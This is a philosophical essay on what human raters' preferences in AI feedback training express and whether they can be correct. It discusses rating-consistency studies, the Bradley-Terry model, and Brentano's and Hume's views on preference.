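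A preferring can still be correct or mistaken. Its formal object is betterness, so it is correct to prefer one thing to another only if the first is better. Whatever makes one reply better than another, if A isn't better than B, Maya's preferring is mistaken. She may even know this, since A can strike her as better even while she judges that B is, just as flying can feel dangerous to someone who knows it is safe. Of the five accounts, this one makes preferences most like emotions.

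It is less clear that preferrings exist. As far as Mulligan knows, only Brentano and some of his Austrian and German heirs have held that they do. Brentano's student Oskar Kraus seems to have persuaded the early Austrian economists to adopt the concept of preference, but not Brentano's account of it. Mulligan thinks the best evidence comes from comparisons of importance. Nietzsche, for example, had the impression that life is a more important value than knowledge, and he wasn't just noticing that life pleased him more. But a critic can say that Nietzsche was more deeply attached to life than to knowledge, and that his preference was only a relation between these two attachments. Mulligan admits that his defence is incomplete and allows that both kinds of preference may exist. If they do, one rater may click on A because it strikes her as better, and another because she likes it more.

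### An overall ranking

Economists often use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen says that anyone who had no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool". Hausman thinks a single ranking can serve economists well if they define it properly. He defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation:

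- **total**, because it takes in everything the person finds relevant to her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do;
- **subjective**, because it ranks the options as she understands them, so that it is sensitive to her beliefs about them;
- **comparative**, because it ranks options against each other;
- an **evaluation**, because the ranking influences what she chooses.

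A total ranking differs from a ranking by self-interest. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win back the Senate though she rightly believes that it won't affect her interests. A total ranking also differs from a partial one, such as Jill's ranking of options by how much they would benefit her uncle. A total ranking needn't be careful. A person may base it on a whim and abandon it after thinking it over.

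Hausman says that total rankings "leave hostages to rational criticism", since Jill may have been careless or ignorant of something important. Whether her ranking can also be correct depends on what an evaluation is. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) wrote that to make a comparative evaluation is to judge one thing better than another in some regard. Such a judgment can be true or false. In the later paper, he calls preferences evaluations only in the sense that they are rankings that influence choices. A ranking of that kind might have no standard of correctness.

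In *What Preferences Really Are*, Erik Angner (2018) takes Hausman's preferences to be judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. He argues that economists neither use this concept nor need any explicit definition of preference. Hausman replies that he never expected economists to describe how people weigh everything, because nobody could produce a complete and consistent ranking of all possible options. This reply makes his definition easier to accept in economics by requiring less of an evaluation, but that also makes it harder to see what could make an evaluation correct.

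The designers also want a partial ranking from Maya rather than a total one. They want to know how the replies compare as answers to this woman, or perhaps only which is more truthful. A total ranking of the two clicks would include all her reasons for pressing a button, which may include her pay, her boredom and a wish to agree with the researchers. It could put A first even if she thought B was the better reply. Hausman notes that a person's partial rankings can conflict. He suggests that Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds while favouring a stronger National Health Service on political ones. So a good answer to the designers may not be a preference in Hausman's sense.

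### A belief about the replies

Maya may believe that A is better. People often use "prefer" for such beliefs, as when a politician says she prefers one policy and means that it is better. This is the easiest state of mind to assess, because Maya's belief is true if A is better and false if it isn't. She can hold it without having any feelings about the replies, and she could believe that B was better while liking A more. Decision theorists have a formal argument against treating desires as beliefs about what is good, but even if it succeeds, raters can still have such beliefs and report them.

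Alternatively, she may believe that A satisfies a written guideline, which can be true even if A is the worse reply. Her click on A may be correct if the guideline is to choose the kinder reply, but it is incorrect if the guideline is to reject replies that make unsupported claims and A makes them, however much she likes A. This interpretation fits the role Coyne describes in which raters stand in for the designers.

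### How the wording of the task matters

Hausman observes that we often ask about preferences without using the word. We ask people which option they would like, which they would choose or which they think would be better, and these needn't be the same. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad just wants to know which she chooses. The designers could ask Maya any of these:

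- **"Which reply do you like more?"** She can answer "A" truthfully even if A is the worse reply. She could be wrong about her own likings, but not because of anything about heart attacks.
- **"Which reply is better?"** This calls for a belief about the replies, though a hurried rater may just report which one strikes her as better. Either could be mistaken.
- **"Which reply follows the rules?"** Her answer is right or wrong according to what the guidelines require.

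Identifying the preference behind a rating also requires knowing what the options are. Mulligan distinguishes preferring one thing to another from preferring that one state of affairs hold rather than another. Maya might prefer A as a piece of writing but prefer that the woman be sent B. The question "Which reply is better?" doesn't make clear which preference she should report.

Published instructions combine several of these requests. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's raters, which Lambert recovered after the company deleted them, cover helpfulness and harmlessness as well as truthfulness, which calls for a belief. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. The scale also affects the answers. A five-point scale with a tie in the middle would let Maya report that the replies are about equally good. Anthropic's scale for early versions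 of Claude had eight points and no tie, so even a rater with no preference had to favour one side.

Designers of annotation tasks, in which people label data to train AI systems, face a similar choice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive tasks, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive tasks, in which they apply one view set out in guidelines. Descriptive tasks suit a survey of opinion, and prescriptive tasks suit a company that wants a model to enforce its policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that designers who don't decide between the two get data that serves neither purpose.

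To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked another, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", and gave it detailed guidelines. A control group got the second question with only a short definition of hate speech. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

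| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but asking about criteria instead of feelings made almost none by itself. The control group and the group asked about their feelings also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views whichever question they are asked. If raters do the same, writing "Which reply is more truthful?" above the buttons may not be enough to make Maya set her likings aside.

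The experiment used yes-or-no labels for hate speech, so the effect on comparisons between replies could be larger or smaller. Agreement also does not show that annotators are correct, since twenty people who apply the same bad guideline will agree. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement on a descriptive task is ambiguous too, because annotators may have different views or some may have made errors.

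### Looking behind the click

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guidelines they relied on, and proposes that they list the relevant ones with each label. Designers could then tell whether Maya chose A because it was kind or because she thought its claim was accurate. But a rater who chose A because she liked it could look for a suitable guideline afterwards, so the record wouldn't always reveal her real reason.

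Another approach is to infer what lies behind people's preferences from many of their reactions. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) modelled 19 attributes of comments on the discussion site Reddit, including formality, humour, empathy and appeals to values such as tradition. They had a large language model rewrite comments to be more or less formal, for example, while keeping the rest of the content the same, and used the results to train a small model to recognise each attribute. Another model learned how much weight to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments a community had rated more highly. Across 45 communities, its predictions were on average 46.6 per cent more accurate than those of the general-purpose language model GPT-4o. It gave more weight to empathy in support groups, for example, and to sarcasm and directness in communities built around conflict.

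These weights help to predict approval, but we can't tell the voters' state of mind from them. Li and colleagues measured preference as upvotes minus downvotes, and a person may upvote a comment because she enjoys it, agrees with it or thinks others should see it. If empathetic comments get more votes in a support group, its members may like empathy, or they may believe that empathetic advice is better for people in distress.

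Li and colleagues prefer votes to annotators' reports partly because annotators may give answers that make them look good. In their example, one reply recommends *Planet Earth* or *Nomadland* as something relaxing to watch, and the other recommends *Love Island* or *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. Li and colleagues suggest that annotators may choose the "cultured" reply over the "fun" one because of response bias. Some may, but an annotator who would rather watch *Love Island* may also sincerely believe that *Planet Earth* is the better recommendation. If the designers asked her which reply was better, she answered honestly, and they would misread her only if they took her answer as a report of what she likes.

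## Testing whether a rating is more than noise

Maya's click may express a liking, a belief about the replies or an effort to follow the rules. It may also express nothing lasting, and she might have chosen B if she had seen the same two replies an hour later. A standard statistical way to handle such variation is to assume that each option has a hidden score for the person choosing, and that she picks the higher-scoring option unless random error leads her to pick the other. On this noisy-signal view, the designers only need to estimate the scores, and they needn't ask whether any preference is correct.

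### A hidden score plus random error

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. He supposed that when a person compares two things, each produces a reaction that varies from moment to moment around a typical strength, and she picks whichever produces the stronger reaction at the time. If the typical strengths are far apart, she almost always picks the same thing, and if they are close, she often switches. Thurstone applied the model to perceptions and also to opinions, such as students' judgments of which crimes are more serious. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version that is easier to calculate with. Each option has a positive number for its strength, and its chance of being chosen is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An option twice as strong as the other therefore has a two-in-three chance of being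 chosen.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this idea to train AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People with no special expertise compared pairs of clips of the systems' behaviour. *B-Pref* (2021) explains that the method adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and converts the totals into a probability that a person will prefer one clip to the other. This assumes that raters follow Bradley and Terry's model. People needed to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the systems did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

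For two replies, the model comes down to one formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the replies' scores, which are the logarithms of Bradley and Terry's strengths. Equal scores give each reply a 50 per cent chance. The designers can also estimate the gap between the scores from the votes. If seven of ten raters choose A, the estimate is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Ten votes are weak evidence for this estimate, though. If all ten raters had tossed coins, A would still have about a 17 per cent chance of getting seven votes or more.

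One strength of the model is that it makes predictions that could fail. Suppose B in turn beats some reply C by seven to three. The gaps add up, so A should score about 1.69 higher than C, and about 84 per cent of raters should choose A over C. If only half do, the model is wrong about these replies. The model also explains why asking several people helps. If each rater has a 70 per cent chance of picking the higher-scoring reply, and their errors are independent, a majority of eleven will pick it about 92 per cent of the time.

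Defenders of the noisy-signal view can accept that people are sometimes wrong about what is better. They can still say that designers don't have to settle such questions, because a system can learn to do what people want without anyone having a theory of what makes one reply better than another. The results of Christiano and colleagues support this to some extent. But the researchers could check what the system had learned in a game against the game's own score, which they had withheld from it, and no such score exists for replies to a grieving daughter.

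The model also works less well when errors aren't random. *B-Pref* warns that designers may infer the wrong preferences if they don't allow for a systematic bias among raters. Lambert gives the example of people whose preferences shift as they label many items in a row, while the model treats each answer as independent of the last. Shared false beliefs are even worse. If most raters think that heart attacks like the father's are always fatal, asking a thousand of them will only make the designers more confident in a score based on that mistake.

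### Three ways to get seventy per cent

Even without shared mistakes, the same percentage can come from populations with very different preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of a large population choose A. Everyone might lean slightly towards A and choose it seven times out of ten. Or 70 per cent might firmly prefer A and 30 per cent firmly prefer B. Or 40 per cent might firmly prefer A while the other 60 per cent have no opinion and guess, so that half of them choose A by chance.

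The formula gives a gap of 0.85 in every case, but the gap means something different each time. Where everyone leans slightly towards A, it reflects how weak their preferences are. In the divided population, nobody has a weak preference, and the gap reflects only the sizes of the two groups. Where most people guess, nobody prefers B, and the 30 per cent who chose it have no objection to A.

The designers can tell these populations apart by asking the same people again. The table shows the results they should expect if people don't remember their earlier answers.

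| Population | Choose A | Give the same answer twice | Of those who chose B, share who choose A the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% firmly prefer A, 60% guess | 70% | 70% | 50% |

A second round of ten answers would be too few to show whether a rating is more than noise, and real populations will be mixtures. Repeating the questions can also mislead, because someone who always clicks on the left-hand reply will look perfectly consistent until the designers swap the replies' positions.

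### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. A rating scale with no tie option doesn't give raters a similar way to indicate that they have no preference.

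In other cases people do have a preference, but they form it while answering. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. If a higher price means a person values a bet more, their ranking when pricing was the reverse of their ranking when choosing. Slovic later described this as the construction of preference. In his account, people build a ranking from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a complete one they already have.

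The wording of the options can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. The other group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option, although it was the same programme. The two groups contained different people, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, but it does show that the wording affected many answers without any change in the outcomes to justify it.

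A constructed preference is closer to an emotion than a non-attitude is. Maya may choose A if she has just read about the daughter's grief and kindness is on her mind, but B if she has just read an instruction to be truthful. Either way, she is responding to something about the replies. Similarly, a walker's fear may come and go as she notices and forgets the drop beside the path, but it can fit the danger whenever she feels it. A rater with no opinion isn't responding to anything about the replies, so there is no preference to assess.

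### Consistency in two sets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that designers should find out which of these things they have collected before they combine any answers. They propose four tests, all of which look for consistency:

- Does the rater give the same answer to the same question at another time?
- Does she give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Does she give the same answer when the options appear in a different order?
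- Do her answers to different questions about the same value agree with each other?

They applied the first two tests to existing ratings. One set came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the rater. The other set came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

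Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of her pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few careless people.

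The rate of inconsistency depends heavily on which pairs Ghafouri and colleagues include. In an appendix, they count 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same level of similarity and find 55 per cent of them inconsistent. Many of the PluriHarms pairs are similar requests that differ in how harmful they are. By the appendix's definitions, 106 of the differences in PluriHarms went the way the researchers expected, with the rater giving the more harmful request a clearly higher score, so it would be odd to count these as inconsistencies.

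The repeated ratings in PRISM are a cleaner test. In 44 cases, a person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion lies behind the answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
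| Constructed preference: the rater forms it on the spot | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task or the rater's attention fails | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: a real attitude, here one not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

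The counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at cases where the scores already differed. They also assigned the types by interpretation. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content, and decided that nobody could about a routine greeting. They then classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as evidence that their types are meaningful, but it follows almost directly from how they sorted the cases.

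The "Hello" case may have another explanation. Kirk and colleagues showed people up to four replies to their opening message at once. A person who used the slider to compare those replies might put "Hi there!" near the bottom when the others were warmer and at the top when the others were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases where the message, reply and model were identical, but they didn't require the other replies on the screen to be the same. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider introduces some noise within each person's ratings, since it is more demanding than a simple choice.

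### The reactor and the angry cat-lovers' problem

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of requests. Nearly all the raters had scored most of these pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. On those, 71 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. The most extreme case involved two requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's power by changing its boron levels while overriding its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to the version about ignoring alarms and 0 to the version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

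That rater's scores are hard to defend, but the two versions may not be quite equivalent. Raters on average saw some difference, giving one version 80 and the other 65. One request is for "rapidly" increasing reactivity, which sounds like sabotage, while the other is for maximising power output, which could sound like an engineer's aim to someone who knows little about reactors. On a pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, only 5 per cent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart.

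In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly more harmful, yet in 8 per cent of the paired ratings the less harmful request was rated more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Someone who thought any such request deserved 100 should have given 100 to both. A slip of the hand seems as likely an explanation as the lack of an opinion.

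Another of the four pairs is more debatable. Both requests ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, and one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected this addition to lower the rating, and they suggest that a rater who gave the request with the addition 45 and the other 0 wasn't really engaging with the content. But a suspicious rater might think that people add such explanations to get dangerous information. A single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree.

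### How many verdicts would change

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with across randomly chosen requests. The half of the raters who varied less gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Because the less consistent raters were more lenient, they conclude that inconsistency isn't random error around a common average.

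This measure may be a poor guide to whether people contradict themselves, because the requests within a theme aren't equally harmful. A careful rater might give 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 90 to a request for help stealing someone's identity. A rater who gives both 90 because both involve privacy will look more consistent. Some of the lenient raters may therefore be among the most discerning.

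The paper's headline figure is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for calling a request harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3 per cent, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two, 28 requests or 18.7 per cent, but nobody would apply both filters at once. The dataset also makes reversals more likely than usual, because Li, Mire and colleagues chose to favour borderline requests, aiming to take 64 per cent of requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

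The same ratings also show considerable order. Li, Mire and colleagues found that features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in scores. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits, including how these combined, accounted for about 7 per cent. The researchers infer that disagreement isn't simply noise. Individual raters could still be very inconsistent, since a hundred inconsistent raters can show a clear pattern on average. Ghafouri and colleagues' own measure also suggests that the ratings aren't simply noise, because most raters varied less within a theme than they would have by chance.

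Nobody yet knows how much the inconsistency matters for training. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question.

### Whether a better model of noise would be enough

A defender of the noisy-signal view can accept these findings and ask for a better model. The model could include a separate error rate for each rater and adjust for guessing and confusing questions. Someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts would then count as having a weak preference for A, and designers could reasonably train a system on that preference.

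Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and are often the right way to treat a constructed preference. But they argue that the four types of response need different remedies. A rater's answer carries no information about her values if she has no opinion, but if her opinion depends on the wording, her answer is informative as long as the wording stays the same. Treating both cases as larger or smaller amounts of noise would hide this difference. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency.

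A model can adjust for how lenient each rater is, so the point about leniency isn't decisive. A defender could build the four types into a model too. But if each person votes only once, no model can distinguish a population of guessers from a divided one. Both sides therefore need data in which the same people answer the same question more than once, which most preference datasets lack.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking each rater 5 to 8 per cent of the questions again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeated questions would expose raters who answer at random, but designers would also need reworded questions to detect constructed preferences. Neither check would reveal that raters understand the question differently. If Maya takes "helpful" to mean comforting and a colleague takes it to mean informative, both can answer consistently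 even though they are judging different qualities.

### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from errors

Even unlimited repetition would leave a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to separate what the person wants, which they call her reward function, from how she turns those wants into actions, which they call her planner. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes.

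Behaviour alone provably can't determine what a person wants, because for any behaviour and any set of wants, some way of turning wants into choices would produce that behaviour. Suppose Maya chooses A every time. She may want A and choose what she wants. She may want B and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and click on A regardless. All three accounts predict the same clicks, so even an observer who already knew everything she would do couldn't tell which was true, and watching her for longer wouldn't help.

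Preferring simpler accounts doesn't rule out the one on which she wants B but always chooses A. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. Some absurd accounts, such as the one on which she wants nothing, are among the simplest. An account that people would find reasonable has to specify many biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is therefore likely to be more complex, though this last step is a conjecture. Their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

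The same ambiguity affects Bradley and Terry's model. We would expect A to get seven votes in ten if A scores 0.85 more than B and raters tend to choose the reply they prefer, but also if B scores 0.85 more and raters tend to choose the reply they don't prefer. Everyone sensibly ignores the second possibility, but they can't rule it out from the votes alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption, and compare the problem with Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They note that people attribute preferences and mistakes to each other all the time and often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The result means that anyone who calls part of a person's behaviour an error has to rely on some view of what that person should have done, but it doesn't make all such views equally good.

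*Normative assumptions*, an essay that develops this idea, illustrates it with anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Almost everyone calls this a bias. If people instead offer more because the seller has complimented them in a broadcast to the whole world, the essay classes their response as perfectly rational. It places the response to a private compliment somewhere in between. In all three cases something other than the product changes the offer, and we call its influence a bias only when we think it shouldn't matter. A comment on the essay similarly suggests that people who lose money by choosing in circles might enjoy doing so and be paying for the pleasure.

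If Maya chooses A seven times out of ten in identical conditions, a statistician can describe the variation in her answers without appealing to a norm. But the designers also want to treat A as what she really prefers and her three choices of B as errors, when she may have chosen B on the occasions when she thought hardest. Ghafouri and colleagues face the same issue when they sort responses into types. They call the "Hello" scores a non-attitude because they can't think of anything about the greeting that would merit such different ratings, which is a judgment about what kind of response would fit. Designers need a judgment of this kind to decide what counts as noise, even though the noisy-signal view was supposed to let them avoid it.

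### Consistent and mistaken

Suppose Maya passes every test by choosing A again a week later, when A appears on the right, and when the question is worded differently. The designers then have good evidence that her rating reflects a stable attitude, or at least a stable habit, since someone who always picks the longer reply might also pass. They can ask what the attitude is about and whether it fits, which they couldn't sensibly ask about a coin toss.

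The designers can't infer from a rater's consistency that her preference fits, just as a nervous flyer's dread isn't accurate just because she feels it on every flight. An inconsistent rater may still have an attitude. Someone who switches between A and B may care about both comfort and honesty and find it hard to weigh them, or the replies may be on a par, so that it is permissible to prefer either. The designers might learn more from her hesitation than from Maya's steady choice of a reply whose main claim is unsupported.

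## Setting the standard: a preference is correct when its object is better

Maya's preference for reply A has passed every test of consistency. It seems obvious that the preference is correct only if A is better than B. The philosopher David Hume thought that preferences can't be correct at all. His argument, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), has five steps.

1. Reason discovers what is true and what is false, so a state of mind can conflict with reason only by being false.
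2. A state of mind can be false only if it represents the world as being some way that it isn't.
3. A passion doesn't represent anything. Hume calls it an "original existence", and thinks that being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall does.
4. So no passion can conflict with reason.
5. Preferences are passions, so no preference can conflict with reason.

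Hume accepted this conclusion in its most extreme form. He thought it wasn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose a means that won't work. But he held that in both cases only the false belief is strictly unreasonable. The sceptic is following Hume in saying that the father's only mistake about the car seat is in his belief.

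The third step is the most doubtful, because anger, unlike height, seems to be about something, such as an insult. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) disputes a common reading on which Hume thinks passions contain no ideas that could give them objects, and points out that he doesn't say so. On a milder reading, Maya's preference can be about the two replies without being a copy of anything, so it doesn't have to match anything.

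Even the milder version seems to prove too much. If it worked for preferences, it would also work for fear, and nobody with true beliefs could have an unreasonable fear. But the nervous flyer correctly believes that flying is safe, and her dread still seems mistaken. A follower of Hume could reply that fear involves an appearance of danger, while preferring involves no appearance of anything. That may be right, but the reply gives up the general argument about passions and needs separate support.

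### Brentano's reply

In 1889 the philosopher Franz Brentano gave a lecture to the Vienna Law Society that became *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. In *Brentano's Metaethics*, Olson explains that Brentano divided mental acts into three kinds. In a presentation, a person merely has something in mind, such as the fiords of New Zealand. In a judgment, she accepts or rejects it. In an emotion, she loves or hates it, where "love" and "hate" cover every way of being for or against something. Only judgments and emotions can be correct or incorrect. Hume had compared passions to thirst, but Brentano thought they were more like judgments.

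He then explained value in terms of correctness. Something is good if it is correct to love it and bad if it is correct to hate it. The number 2 is indifferent, because neither response is correct. One thing is better than another if it is correct to prefer it. Brentano regarded preference as an emotion and not as a disposition to choose. He described it as loving one thing more than another, but denied that "more" means more intensely. (Mulligan's account of preferring descends from this one.)

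Brentano thought Hume's arguments showed that people need feelings to make moral judgments, but not that moral judgments are feelings. In his view, someone who judges that knowledge is good is judging that it is correct to love knowledge, and that judgment can be true or false.

We still need to explain how a preference could be correct if it doesn't describe anything. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Evaluative-Attitudinal Account of Will and Emotion*, answers this by distinguishing what an attitude is about from how it presents it. If you want chocolate, your desire is about chocolate, not about chocolate being good. But wanting it is a way of taking it to be good, much as believing something is a way of taking it to be true. By extension, Maya's preference could be a way of taking A to be better, even if she never thinks "A is better." Her preference would then be mistaken if A wasn't better.

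Kriegel concedes that Brentano has no direct argument for this view. Brentano cites predecessors, including Aristotle and Kant, and seems to have liked the symmetry between belief and desire. Someone who doesn't see that symmetry can still side with Hume, so Brentano has shown how preferences could have a standard of correctness but has not proved that they do.

### Preferences that feel correct

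Brentano thought people discover which emotions are correct by experiencing them as correct. He started from self-evident judgments, such as that three equals two plus one. He thought that if you compare this judgment with its denial, you notice a quality that the denial lacks. This quality isn't a feeling of certainty, since people are often certain of things that are false. You can make the same comparison with an emotion by loving a piece of knowledge for its own sake and then imagining that you hate it for its own sake. Only the love will seem correct. And since you love it simply as knowledge, you can see that it would be correct to love other knowledge too.

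The method is fairly persuasive when we compare pleasure with pain, but it can't settle disputes. Maya can compare her preference for A with an imagined preference for B and find that only the first feels correct. A rater who chose B can do the same and get the opposite result. Brentano would have to say that at least one of them has confused strong conviction with an experience of correctness, but he offers them no further way to find out which.

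Olson calls it "a very big 'if'" whether people have this kind of access to correctness. Baldwin (1999), in *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore*, concludes that the appeal to experience is no longer tenable, though he thinks Brentano's account of value has many advantages. He considers relying on common sense instead, but we would then need a reason to think our natural sentiments are generally reliable. Baldwin expects any such reason to lead towards the kind of naturalism about ethics that Brentano rejected.

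Brentano also had little to offer on hard comparisons. According to Moore's (1903) review of *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Brentano held that one thing is better than another only if it has more good parts or fewer bad ones. By that rule, a reply that is both kind and honest is better than one that is only kind. But the rule doesn't help the raters with the choice they have to make, between a kinder reply and a more honest one.

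### From "correct" to "required"

G. E. Moore thought Brentano's book was the best discussion of the principles of ethics he knew, but he objected to its definition of "better". He denied that any single feeling is directed at both of the things compared. He thought that when we say someone prefers one thing to another, we mean either that she likes it more or that she chooses it. Maya may be correct to like A as much as she does even if B deserves to be liked no less, and correct to choose A even if choosing B would be equally correct. Either way, her preference for A over B could be correct without A being better.

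Moore's second point holds even if he is wrong about the feeling. If "correct" only means "permissible", a correct preference for A doesn't show that A is better, because the two replies might be on a par. But Brentano held that if it is correct to love something, it is incorrect to hate it. If preferences work the same way, a correct preference for A rules out a correct preference for B. Roderick Chisholm, who took up Brentano's theory in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986), made this explicit by using the word "required". So the standard should be that A is better than B if people ought to prefer A, not merely if they may.

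In *Value*, Rabinowicz (2013) traces the idea through several other philosophers. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1884 that the good is what we would desire if our desires were in harmony with reason. A. C. Ewing, the idea's main defender in the mid-twentieth century, defined the good as the fitting object of a favourable attitude. By "fitting" he meant that one ought to have the attitude, but he distinguished this "ought" from the moral one, since pleasure is worth wanting even if nobody has a duty to want it. The idea then received little attention until T. M. Scanlon revived it in 1998, using the notion of reasons instead of fit. On his account, to be valuable is to have *other* properties that give people reasons to respond favourably.

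### Whether the definition is circular

W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that definitions of this kind are circular. To admire someone, he argued, is partly to think that she is good. If being good means being worthy of admiration, then it means being worthy of being thought good, which uses the word being defined. Ewing replied that admiration is a response to someone's ordinary qualities, such as her courage, and that the admirer needn't also think she is good.

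Ross's objection is more serious for preferences. The best reason so far for thinking that Maya's preference can be mistaken is that, in preferring A, she takes A to be better. But if being better means being correctly preferred, then A is better if it is correct to take A to be better. We can avoid this circle by describing preference without mentioning betterness, for instance as a ranking that influences choice, but then it is no longer clear why a preference should match anything.

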